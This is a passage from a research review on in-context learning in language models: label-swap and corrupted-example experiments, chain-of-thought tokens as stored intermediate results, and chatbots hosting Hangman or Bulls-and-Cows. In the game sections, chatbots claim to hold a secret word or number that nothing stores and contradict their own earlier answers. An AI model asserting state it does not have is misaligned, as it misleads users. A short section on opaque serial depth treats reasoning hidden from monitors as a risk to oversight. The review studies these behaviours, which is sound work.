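| Gemma-3-1B | 16% | 27% | 33% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13% | 15% | 18% | 91% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 27% | 37% | 93% |

Only Llama-3.1-8B without post-training clearly followed the swapped labels more often than not. Its post-trained version was ten points lower, in line with the Flan-PaLM result. A rate near 50% is hard to interpret because random answers would give the same rate. But every rate was still rising when the experiment stopped at eight examples, and Wei and colleagues had used 32. On a hate-speech task, even Gemma-3-1B gave the swapped label 64% of the time after eight examples, compared with 73% accuracy when the labels were correct. It had little to override on that task, since it got only 30% right without examples.

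In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with even smaller models. They tested seven models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights, including some state-space models, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of attending to all of it. They consistently replaced each label with another and counted the replacement as correct. All seven models scored higher with examples than without, and the transformers gained most from additional examples.

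This shows that small models respond to a consistent swap, but not that they fully adopt it. A model that knows the ordinary meanings starts far below chance when the swapped labels count as correct, so one that rises from 10% to 50% accuracy may only be guessing. Together, the two studies suggest that small models move towards the swapped labels gradually, and that eight examples are often too few to take them past 50%.

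### Examples that all have the same label

The set of labels in a prompt can override meaning even when there is no new pairing to learn. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models (0.8 to 8 billion weights) eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", then asked them to classify a description that fitted the other label, such as "barks, fetches sticks". The models chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the prompt had equal numbers of both labels.

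The models may have taken the task to be "always say cat", which is a sensible reading of eight identical labels. Liu therefore tried varied nonsense labels: "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on these five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu takes this as evidence against the Bayesian theory of in-context learning, arguing that meaningless labels should leave the model free to return to a sensible answer. But a Bayesian learner could also conclude that the task is to reply with one of these odd words, which would make "dog" a wrong answer.

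The internal evidence is harder to dismiss. Liu used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at earlier layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers favoured "dog" almost every time, even when all the examples had the label "cat". That preference had disappeared by layer 14 of 16, so the model had computed the ordinary answer before later layers replaced it. In another small model, Pythia-1B, activation patching linked the effect to attention. Copying the attention outputs of three layers from a run with balanced labels recovered 98% of the lost probability.

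These results come mostly from models without post-training. When Liu prompted Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in its chat format, the gap between uniform and balanced labels narrowed to 18 points. Another post-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did better with uniform labels than with balanced ones, so the effect may not carry over to ordinary chatbots.

### One corrupted example

Examples can also contradict each other. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, changed a single example in tasks where pretrained knowledge is no help. In one of them, a question mark stands for plus, minus or times:

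> 8 ? 6 = 14
>
> 3 ? 5 = 8
>
> 7 ? 2 = 5
>
> 9 ? 4 = 13
>
> 6 ? 3 =

Three examples fit addition, which gives 9, but the third example in the prompt fits subtraction, which gives 3. In the other task, the model had to learn the meanings of invented words, and one example gave the wrong translation for one of them. The researchers tested four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on prompts of up to eight examples, and let them reason before answering.

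One corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 in the worst case. Accuracy still fell when the prompt contained seven correct examples and only one corrupted one. In the arithmetic task, when the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B. Choosing at random between the two wrong operators would have matched the corrupted rule only half the time. Qwen3-4B made almost no mistakes with clean examples, so the task itself was not hard for it.

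One bad example can do a lot of harm in the operator task, although Min and colleagues could randomise all the labels with little effect on performance. The tasks differ in what the model can use besides the examples. In sentiment classification, pretrained knowledge supports the correct labels. In the operator task, the models were close to guessing without examples, so they had no knowledge outside the prompt to help them identify the wrong line. The prompt also didn't indicate that it might contain an error, and no single operator fits all four lines.

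Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the residual stream and could detect both the correct and the corrupted rule in the early and middle layers, but a clear preference for either rule appeared only in the late layers. They also identified heads that reacted strongly to the corrupted example, and late heads that then gave less support to the correct rule. Switching off a few of these heads improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, but by less than 2% in Qwen3-4B, so these heads account for only part of the problem.

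### The number and order of examples

The Bayesian theory gives a standard for how much the examples ought to matter. Suppose a model expects a share ε of labels to be wrong, and has seen *n* examples with swapped labels and *m* with ordinary ones. Then

odds of swapped to ordinary = prior odds · ((1 − ε) / ε)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

If ε is 10%, each swapped example multiplies the odds of a swap by 9. Even if the model initially gives a swap a one-in-a-million chance, eight swapped examples bring the odds to 43 to 1 in its favour. The models in the table above had follow rates of only 18% to 63%, far below what those odds imply. With seven examples for one operator and one for another, the same reasoning favours the majority by more than 500,000 to 1, yet models often followed a single corrupted example. By this simple standard, models give too little weight to consistent examples that contradict their training,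 and too much to a lone exception when their training has no bearing on the answer.

The formula depends only on the difference between *n* and *m*, so the order of the examples should not matter. Kossen and colleagues tested this by changing the labels partway through the prompt. Some prompts switched from ordinary labels to swapped ones, others did the reverse, and others alternated. After equal numbers of ordinary and swapped labels, the models favoured whichever kind had come last. Liu found an extreme case of this preference, in which one correct example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came just before the question, after seven misleading ones, but had no effect at the start of the prompt.

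Favouring recent examples can be reasonable. The formula assumes a single rule for the whole prompt, but real documents change subject, and the latest lines are often the best guide to the next. In the operator task, however, the harm done by a corrupted example depended on its position, even though all the examples were meant to count equally.

Wang and colleagues found that adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy in most models when 75% of the labels were correct and lowered it when 25% or fewer were. Accuracy changed little after eight examples. Adding examples also does not necessarily help when they all have the same misleading label. Pythia-1B still scored 0% with 16 such examples.

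Liu cites *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, a 2024 paper by Agarwal and colleagues, as showing that prompts with hundreds of examples can overcome biases from training. Krishna Kumar cites the same paper as showing that smaller models still struggle to override learned meanings with that many examples. Both claims can be true if the outcome depends on the model's size as well as the number of examples. The plateau that Kossen and colleagues observed would then be a limit of the models and context windows of 2023. The newer experiments with swapped labels don't settle this, since they used at most 32 examples and models of no more than 12 billion weights.

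## Intermediate results that are written down, and a secret word that is not

Besides the prompt examples it is given, a model's context can contain intermediate results that the model writes itself. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025) compares these results to variables, the named slots where a computer program stores a number for later use.

The comparison used a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned to multiply large numbers and to find the best path through a grid. Some versions learned to give the answer directly, and others learned to write out the working first. In multiplication, the accuracy of the direct versions began to drop when both numbers had three digits, and they failed completely on larger numbers. The versions that wrote out the working were nearly perfect.

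### One multiplication, step by step

To multiply 3,773 by 6,821, the model takes the digits of 6,821 from right to left, writes a partial product for each, and then adds them up:

| Digit of 6,821 | Partial product | Total so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,773 | 3,773 |
| 2 (tens) | 75,460 | 79,233 |
| 8 (hundreds) | 3,018,400 | 3,097,633 |
| 6 (thousands) | 22,638,000 | 25,735,633 |

Each partial product has smaller steps. For the 8, the model starts with 3 × 8 = 24 and writes "digit 4, carry 2". It then computes 7 × 8 = 56, adds the carry to get 58, and writes "digit 8, carry 5". The model works out the 58 internally, from a product and a carry that it can read, and never writes it down.

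In the grid task, the model must find the path with the largest sum from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The standard method, dynamic programming, computes a total for each cell by adding the cell's number to the larger of the totals above it and to its left. In one example from the paper, a cell contains 61, the total above it is 20 and the total to its left is 56, so the model writes 61 + 56 = 117. The total in the bottom right cell is the answer.

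Zhu and colleagues then removed all the words from the multiplication text ("calculate", "carry", "result of") and trained the model on the numbers and symbols alone. It did as well as before or slightly better, so later steps in arithmetic need the values but not the words around them. This may not hold for other kinds of reasoning, where it is harder to tell which words store a result.

They also replaced some of the numbers with latent tokens, vectors that the model produces and reads in place of ordinary text. Each vector had ten entries for every digit of the number, with a 1 in the entry for the right digit and 0 in the others. Accuracy on multiplication hardly changed, and on five-digit numbers it rose. On grids of four rows and five columns, where the stored numbers were larger, accuracy fell by 9%. The latent tokens here were closer to a change of notation than to private thought,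 because the researchers trained the model to put an exact, known number into each vector, and it still wrote the partial products in digits.

### Changing a carry by hand

A model could write correct working and still get its answer some other way. To test this, Zhu and colleagues changed one number in the working, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In 8,493 × 7, the first step is 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a carry of 2. They changed the carry to 4. The model used the changed carry, so its next step came to 67 instead of 65 and its product to 59,471 instead of 59,451.

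Of 9,999 altered multiplications, 7,383 (74%) ended in the answer that the altered number implied. The success rate on the grids was much higher. This is good evidence that the model uses what it has written, at least after training on thousands of texts in which every answer follows from the working. It is weaker evidence that a general-purpose chatbot uses the looser reasoning it writes unprompted.

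In the largest group of failures, 1,291 cases, the model took a shortcut. In one, it was multiplying 7,967 by 1,000, and the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as it should, but the model still gave the original product. It had apparently learned that multiplying by 1 means copying the number, so it copied 7,967 from the question instead of using the digits it had written. In another 767 cases it added the partial products wrongly, and in 496 it wrote a partial product that didn't match the digits above it.

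A single step can also require too much calculation. Zhu and colleagues merged neighbouring latent tokens, reducing 25 to nine, so that each new token required up to three rounds of comparing and adding. The model computed one- and two-digit values almost as accurately as before, but its accuracy on longer values fell to nearly zero. With or without merging, classifiers trained on the model's internal states could decode the next value only from about layer 20 onward, which left few layers for a further calculation.

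### Why another token helps

One pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers. An attention head in layer 10 can read what the first nine layers computed at earlier positions, but not what later layers computed there. However long the prompt is, the number of layers therefore limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence, each using the result of the one before. Writing a token avoids this limit because the last layer's result becomes new input to the first layer in the next pass. In a model with 30 layers, writing 100 tokens allows a calculation to run through as many as 3,000 layers in sequence.

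In 2021, Nye and colleagues proposed giving models space to write down intermediate results, which they called a "scratchpad". The term "chain of thought" followed in 2022. Later passes read the sequence of tokens, as Boman (2026) points out in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, and the characters on the screen are only a rendering of those tokens.

A related measure, opaque serial depth, has become important for people who want to monitor a model by reading its reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) defined it as the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything a person can interpret, such as written text. A model with greater depth could do more reasoning without writing it down. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns the definition into a specific measure that AI companies could report.

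### What the theorems prove

Complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the length *n* of its input, makes the argument about layers precise. Theorists have shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, whose internal numbers have about log *n* bits, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ in a single pass. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, including gates that output whichever value most of their inputs have.

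Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what changes when the model may write *t* tokens before it answers. They compared it with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. If CoT(*t*) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve in this way, then

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ SPACE(*t* + log *n*)

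CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²), up to logarithmic factors

TIME and SPACE contain the problems that a Turing machine can solve within that many steps or that much memory, up to a constant factor. The consequences depend on how much the model writes:

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Few more, if any |
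| About *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading, and some harder problems |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Finding a ball under five cups after a long series of swaps is the kind of problem in the third row. It needs only five states, one per cup, but each swap acts on the result of the last. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which log *n* tokens would help. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), lists the stronger result that a softmax transformer with that many tokens is still confined to TC⁰.

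The proof of the first inclusion shows how a context can serve as memory even though nothing in it can be overwritten. The transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine, recording which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol now under the machine's head, the transformer first adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position on the tape. It then finds the most recent step at which the head was there and reads the symbol the machine wrote at that step. This kind of lookup is hard for real models when the context contains many similar values.

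The proof relies on an idealised network in which attention is shared equally among the best-matching positions and goes to no others, a position can't attend to itself, and vectors are normalised slightly differently from usual. More recently, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) came closer to real models in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*. They simulate Turing machines with ordinary softmax attention and rounded numbers, but their network has to grow with the logarithm of the context length. If the model regularly condenses its reasoning into a summary, the network's size depends on how much memory the calculation needs instead of how long it takes. In experiments with Sudoku puzzles, their theory was a closer match to what transformers could learn than earlier, high-precision results were.

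Most of these comparisons also rest on an unproved assumption. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved that TC⁰ and P are different classes, though mathematicians widely believe they are. If they were the same, even a polynomial number of written tokens would add nothing. However, written tokens provably help transformers whose internal numbers have a fixed number of bits. In one pass, such a model can't decide whether most of the bits in a long input are ones. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that, with enough written tokens, it can compute anything a polynomial-size circuit can, including this.

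The theorems don't explain why Qwen-2.5-1.5B failed at three-digit multiplication. Multiplication of whole numbers is in TC⁰, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes, so a sufficiently wide transformer with the right weights could do it in one pass. Training did not find such weights in this small model. A theorem about what a transformer can express shows only that suitable weights exist. The written steps may help mainly by breaking the task into pieces that are easy to learn.

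### Answers without written reasoning

Much larger models also manage only a few dependent steps when they have to answer immediately. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models a task in which each step required retrieving a value and combining it with the result so far. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with about 670 billion and one trillion weights, could not complete more than six steps in a single answer without a chain of thought. Models completed considerably more steps when they used one.

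*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that newer models do better at mathematics without written reasoning when the prompt repeats the problem or adds meaningless filler. The tests included arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations and a set of 907 mostly easy competition problems. When the prompt repeated the problem five times, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 38% of the competition problems at one level of difficulty without any written reasoning.

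Repetition probably helps because every position in the second copy can use information from the whole problem. Filler gives the model more positions at which to calculate in parallel. Neither lets the model carry out a longer chain of dependent steps, because the extra tokens don't contain results from the model's last layer.

A model can also lengthen the chain without writing text. A looped transformer does this by passing its internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such a network can reproduce any deterministic chain of thought in as many rounds as the chain has steps. Nobody could then read the intermediate results, which is why Redwood Research wants companies to disclose such designs.

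Even with written reasoning, long calculations go wrong. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, used about 200,000 prompts to test Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list. They assume that small errors in attention add up over the context until a wrong token wins. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which the model can go wrong. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

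accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*r* *c*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If each token carried its own independent risk of error, accuracy would fall only from 98% to 96% and then 93%. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. It suggests that a sudden drop on long problems needn't mean that a model has stopped reasoning, as some researchers have argued. The same small imprecision could account for it.

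### When the text did not determine the answer

In the 7,967 × 1,000 example, the written working appears to lead to the product, but the model didn't get the product from it. A reader who checked every line of the unaltered text would find no errors and still have a false idea of how the model got its answer.

Boman proposes a test for such cases but has not yet reported results. The experimenter compares the model's direct answer with its answers after four kinds of text: its own reasoning, correct reasoning supplied from outside, the same reasoning with one small error, and irrelevant text of equal length. If the answer changes to match the error, later passes are using the text. If irrelevant text helps as much as real reasoning, the benefit comes from the extra computation, as it does with filler.

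An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the text, or it may have read the altered value, recognised the mistake and corrected it. It may also have found the original value elsewhere, as with 7,967, which was still in the question. Reasoning can influence an answer in other ways, for instance by making the model rely more on its context than on pretrained knowledge.

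### A secret word that nothing stores

In these calculations, the intermediate results stayed in the context until later steps needed them. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word, shows its length as a row of blanks, and fills in letters as the other player guesses them. The host has to remember the word without showing it, but a chatbot often has nowhere to store it.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, asked Google's Gemini 3 to host a game of Hangman in November 2025. A summary of its reasoning showed that it had chosen "GALAXY", and Gemini displayed six blanks. When the user asked whether there was an A, the new summary showed the secret word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no A, although "GALAXY" has two. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also claimed to have a word and answered the question about the A. When asked directly, all three models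 said that no word was stored in the conversation.

"GALAXY" had been in Gemini's working memory for one turn. Hidden reasoning consists of tokens like any other text, so the model could read the word while it composed its first reply. But many chat services remove the reasoning once the reply is finished. At the next turn, Gemini received only the visible conversation, which contained six blanks but not the word, so it had to produce a new word that fitted the blanks.

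Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, looked for other places where a chatbot might keep a secret. The weights are fixed and the same for all users. Long-term memory features store facts about the user, who can inspect them. The key-value cache holds only what can be computed from the weights and the tokens the model has processed. The only random step is the program's choice of each token, so a random choice that the model never writes down is not stored anywhere in the hardware.

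Some services keep the reasoning. OpenAI lets developers feed it back into the next turn, and Anthropic's API keeps it by default for newer Claude models. A host can then look up its secret word if it wrote the word in its reasoning.

### The impossibility argument

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a host whose replies depend only on the visible conversation can't guarantee both that its answers match a fixed secret and that the conversation leaves the secret open. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "GALAXY" and "JUNGLE", and the user asks whether the word contains an A. The host must say yes if the secret is "GALAXY" and no if it is "JUNGLE". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the host will say yes with the same probability in both and can't be reliably right.

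The argument assumes that the same conversation could go with different secret words. A model that always chose the same word after the same request could choose it again at every turn, using its weights as memory. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did choose "planet" far more often than any other word, and GPT-OSS-20B favoured "python", but these preferences were too weak to keep the models consistent.

The proof rules out a commitment to a freely chosen word, but a host without a secret word can still avoid contradicting itself by checking, at every turn, that at least one word fits everything it has said.

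### Testing for a secret, and giving the model private notes

Baldelli and colleagues tested whether a host has a secret word by letting a game run for four turns and then copying the conversation into six branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the other five, they asked whether the secret was a particular word. All five words fitted the clues, and one was the revealed word. The model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the other four. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis.

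They ran 50 games for each combination of model, task and method. Each cell below gives the percentage of games passed, first in Hangman and then in the diagnosis task.

| What the model could read | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The visible conversation only | 2 / 2 | 12 / 26 | 4 / 12 | 12 / 14 |
| Also memories retrieved by Mem0 | 2 / 2 | 6 / 50 | 4 / 20 | 8 / 18 |
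| Also all its earlier reasoning | 94 / 66 | 82 / 54 | 94 / 16 | 98 / 82 |
| Also private notes, updated when it chose to | 50 / 46 | 72 / 50 | 12 / 14 | 78 / 26 |
| Also private notes, updated after every turn | 76 / 70 | 98 / 96 | 92 / 18 | 100 / 56 |

The paper tested four memory systems, including Mem0, that store facts from a conversation and retrieve them later. In Hangman, Mem0 recorded that the user wanted to guess an H and had six lives, but it never stored the secret word. No model scored above 14% in Hangman with any of the four systems. In the diagnosis task, Mem0 raised GPT-OSS-120B from 26% to 50%, so the paper's claim that the systems did no better than having no memory isn't quite true there. That model tended to diagnose sarcoidosis, which may have made it easier to give the same answer twice.

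As a remedy, Baldelli and colleagues propose a short text, hidden from the user, with sections for goals, facts and current notes. The software puts it back into the context at every turn. It worked best when a separate call to the model rewrote the notes after each reply, because the model then didn't have to decide whether to save anything. The notes usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the number needed to keep all the reasoning.

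Private notes did little to help Qwen3-32B in the diagnosis task, where it passed only 18% of games. Without notes, the model often failed by naming the illness in the open conversation, and having a place to store the secret does not stop a model from doing that.

### Bulls-and-Cows

Even when few words fit a Hangman pattern, it is hard to list them all or to tell exactly when a host first contradicted itself. Kocakir and Ugurdag chose Bulls-and-Cows, a game where a computer can check every possible secret. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and scores each guess, giving a plus for each digit in the right place and a minus for each correct digit in the wrong place. If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and 45987 scores −2.

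The first digit can't be zero, so there are 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possible secrets. After each answer, a program lists all the numbers that still fit. If the host is honest and the player always guesses a number from the list, the median number of candidates left is 3,864 after the first guess, then 542, 53.5, 5 and 1 after the next four. If the list becomes empty, the host's answers contradict each other, and no later answer can fix the contradiction.

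In a simulation, a host that gave plausible answers but ignored its earlier ones had contradicted itself in 12% of games after two turns and in 79% after five. A host that took its earlier answers into account on 95% of its turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games, and one that did so on 80% of its turns contradicted itself in 41%.

On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games in Turkish against ChatGPT's voice mode. Each time, ChatGPT said it had picked a number, but no number fit all its answers by turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6 respectively. Until then, the list of candidates shrank about as fast as it would with an honest host, so the early answers didn't reveal the problem. In the fourth game, six answers had left one possible number, 73685. The player guessed it, and ChatGPT scored it +2. Asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT said 34785, but the correct score would then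 have been +2−2. In the other games, it named numbers that contradicted most of its answers or said it had forgotten.

Five games on one account are too few to give a precise failure rate. Scoring is also a separate problem from storing the number. In one game, ChatGPT gave the same score five times in a row, so it may not have compared the digits at all, and storing the number would not have fixed that.

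### Commit, score, reveal

The simulation also included a host that had no secret number but kept perfect track of which numbers were still possible. It answered each guess as if a number picked at random from those were the secret. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against an honest host. They had no way to tell the two hosts apart, so consistent answers don't prove that a number existed from the start. Another host with no secret always gave the answer that left the most numbers possible. It never contradicted itself either, but the average game against it took 8.37 guesses.

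Kocakir and Ugurdag propose a protocol in which the chatbot runs the conversation while ordinary software keeps the secret:

1. *Commit.* A server draws a random number and a long random string called a salt, and stores both where the model can't read them. It then publishes a hash of the two, a fingerprint that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The salt is needed because anyone could otherwise hash all 27,216 numbers and look for a match.
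2. *Score.* For each guess, the model calls a program that compares the digits, and passes on the result.
3. *Reveal.* At the end, the server discloses the number and the salt. The user's app hashes them again and checks that the fingerprint matches the one from the start.

Once the number is revealed, the user can also check every score. The protocol adds a guarantee that private notes lack. With notes, the model has to store the word, compare the letters and keep the word secret, and the user has to trust that the word never changed. In a voice game, the assistant would read out only the first eight characters of the fingerprint. A dishonest server could try salts until a different number produced the same eight characters, so the app also has to show the full fingerprint.

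Kocakir and Ugurdag have not yet tested the protocol in live games. A simpler alternative is to put the secret in a hidden message in the context, which solves the memory problem but leaves the scoring to the model and gives the user nothing to check. They suggest that if a service offers neither tools nor hidden text, the assistant say at the start that it can't keep a number secret and offer to guess instead.

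## Keeping similar items apart: letters N steps back and values that keep changing

A chatbot that hosts Hangman can lose its secret word because the word is no longer in the context. Models also make mistakes about information that is still in the context, especially when it is among similar items. For example, if a patient's record contains a dozen blood-pressure readings and a doctor asks for the latest, a model may return an old one. Researchers have studied such errors with a letter-matching test from psychology and with long lists of values that keep changing.

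### The N-back task

In the N-back task, a person sees one letter at a time and says whether it matches the letter N places earlier. Psychologists have used the task since the 1950s to test working memory, because the person has to keep the last N letters in mind and update them at every step. Here is a 2-back sequence:

| Place | Letter | Letter two places earlier | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
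| 1 | k | none | No match |
| 2 | r | none | No match |
| 3 | t | k | No match |
| 4 | d | r | No match |
| 5 | r | t | No match |
| 6 | d | d | Match |

The fifth letter is a lure, meaning that it repeats a letter from a nearby but wrong position. An "r" appeared three positions earlier, so someone who remembers a recent "r" but not its exact position will wrongly report a match.

Plain accuracy is a poor score for this task. Most letters don't match, so a person who always says "no match" is usually right. Psychologists use a measure of sensitivity called d′ (d-prime) instead:

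d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of matches that the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches they accept. The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A hit rate of 90% with 10% false alarms gives about 2.56, and a hit rate of 60% with 40% false alarms gives about 0.51.

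Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the task to an early version of ChatGPT. It did much worse as N rose from 1 to 3, and they concluded that it had a capacity limit like the human one. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that some models did badly because they misunderstood the task. They had each model write out the letter it was using for the comparison, as in "f and e are different". At 2-back, the weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, named the right letter only 9% of the time, because it kept comparing each letter with the one just before it. Models with middling performance began with the right task but shifted towards 1-back as their mistakes accumulated in the context.

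Llama 3.1 70B, the best model tested, named the right letter 99% of the time at 2-back and 93% at 3-back. When the prompt first worked through examples of every easier level, 85% of its match-or-not answers were right even at 10-back, where always answering "different" would have scored 67%. A low N-back score can therefore have causes other than limited memory, and later experiments have to rule out misunderstanding of the task before attributing a low score to limited memory.

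### Fifteen models and two explanations

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion weights. Each prompt contained an instruction, three solved sequences and a new sequence of 24 letters with four lures. The models had to answer "m" for a match or "-" for no match straight after each letter, without any reasoning. The earlier answers in the prompt were always correct, so a model could not be misled by its own mistakes. In 76 of 90 combinations of model and N, the rule in the instruction fitted the model's answers best. The exceptions were all small models at N = 4 or above.

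The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, had a drop in d′ from 4.28 to 1.15. At N = 2, the models accepted a median of 79% of lures that were one place off, but only 4% of other non-matches. They evidently detected that a letter had appeared recently but got its position wrong.

People make the same kind of error, but forgetting can't be the reason in a transformer. One of two competing explanations, the precision account, is that attention is too blurred to single out one position. The neighbours of the right letter get nearly as high an attention score as the letter itself, so they receive some of the attention. If that is the problem, attention should be in the wrong place when the model errs, and sharpening it should reduce the errors.

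According to the interference account, the model attends to the right letter but makes errors because it mixes that letter's content with that of other recent letters. If so, attention should be on the right letter even when the model answers incorrectly, the model's internal states should contain the information needed for the right answer, and removing the other letters should help more than sharpening attention. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) had already found evidence for this account in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*. The pretrained models they studied represented several items in overlapping form, and performance improved when the researchers suppressed some of the information about those items.

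### Where attention goes on errors

Gong used activation patching to find the heads that mattered most for the task, then checked whether the top five attended to the right line of the prompt at least as much as to the lines on either side. When the model rejected a true match, the heads failed this check in a median of only 16% of cases at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. In most of the other cases, the heads attended to the right line but their output already favoured the wrong answer. In the rest, their output favoured the right answer but later layers did not preserve it.

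This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the heads seem to search for the letter itself rather than count back N places. When the model correctly reported no match, they attended to the target line only about a quarter of the time. On a true match, the target is the same as the current letter, so a head that looks for another "d" will find it without tracking distance. The medians also obscure the results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, where attention was off target on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. Gong points out that the selected heads matter less in larger models, so the measurement may have left out the heads that perform the task there.

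On 91% to 96% of false alarms on lures, by contrast, a neighbouring line, usually the lure, received more attention than the target. The precision account predicts this, but so does a head that searches for a matching letter, since on these trials the matching letter is at the lure. In that case, the model's mistake would be accepting the letter as a match after attending to it, and avoiding this would require information about how far back the letter was.

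To see whether the models had this information, Gong trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to tell matches from lures. Given one of each, the probe scored the match higher almost every time (a median of 100% at N = 2 and 98% at N = 3). The model's own preference for "m" was stronger for the match only 63% and 58% of the time. The probe also identified 95% and 86% of the lures that a model had wrongly accepted. The models had computed where the letter was but made little use of it. A probe can't show why, because a classifier may be able to read information in a form that the rest of the network never learned to use.

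### Sharpening attention or removing distractors

Gong then changed the models' internal states and measured the effect on d′. To sharpen attention, Gong divided a head's attention scores by a number below one before the softmax, which gives the highest-scoring positions a larger share of the attention. To weaken distractors, Gong found the directions in the residual stream that encode letter identity and halved the signal along them for every earlier letter except the target.

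| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
| --- | --- |
| Sharpen the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Halve the letter content of everything but the target | +0.60 |
| Halve the same number of random directions | −0.03 |
| Replace the outputs of the ten most important heads with their averages | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |

Removing distractor content raised d′ in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and N that Gong counted. At N = 2 and 3, it cut the median false-alarm rate from 23% to 9% and left the hit rate almost unchanged (81% before, 83% after). With that content removed, Qwen2.5-14B did better at 3-back than it normally did at 2-back.

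A short formula gives one reason for the difference. If the experimenter removes a fraction α of the distractors' content, then

d′ = (*S* + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)² σ_D² + σ_z²)

*S* is the separation between matches and non-matches that comes from comparing the right letters. The distractors add a bias β, which is negative when lures push non-matches towards "match", and a variance σ_D². All other noise has variance σ_z². Removing distractor content shrinks both β and σ_D², whichever heads the content came through, while sharpening a head removes only what leaks through that head. The formula predicts that removing all the distractor content works best, but complete removal gained only 0.46.

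The two gains are also harder to compare than they look. Blurring every letter except the target requires the experimenter to know the target, so it gives the model a strong hint about where to look. It would help under the precision account too, because attention that strayed to a neighbour would pick up less of the neighbour's letter. Sharpening can backfire, because a head that attends mostly to a lure will then attend to it even more. The experiments make it unlikely that slightly blurred attention is the main problem, but they don't show whether, on lure trials, the model picks the wrong letter or picks it provisionally and then fails to reject it.

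Nor is the weakness built into transformers as such. Gong also trained very small ones on nothing but N-back. A network with a single attention layer got worse as N rose, from a d′ of 2.67 to 2.15, and it has a basic handicap. Suppose it always gives fixed shares of attention to the current letter and the one N places back. Its score is then a sum, *f*(current letter) + *g*(earlier letter), and

[*f*(r) + *g*(r)] + [*f*(t) + *g*(t)] = [*f*(r) + *g*(t)] + [*f*(t) + *g*(r)]

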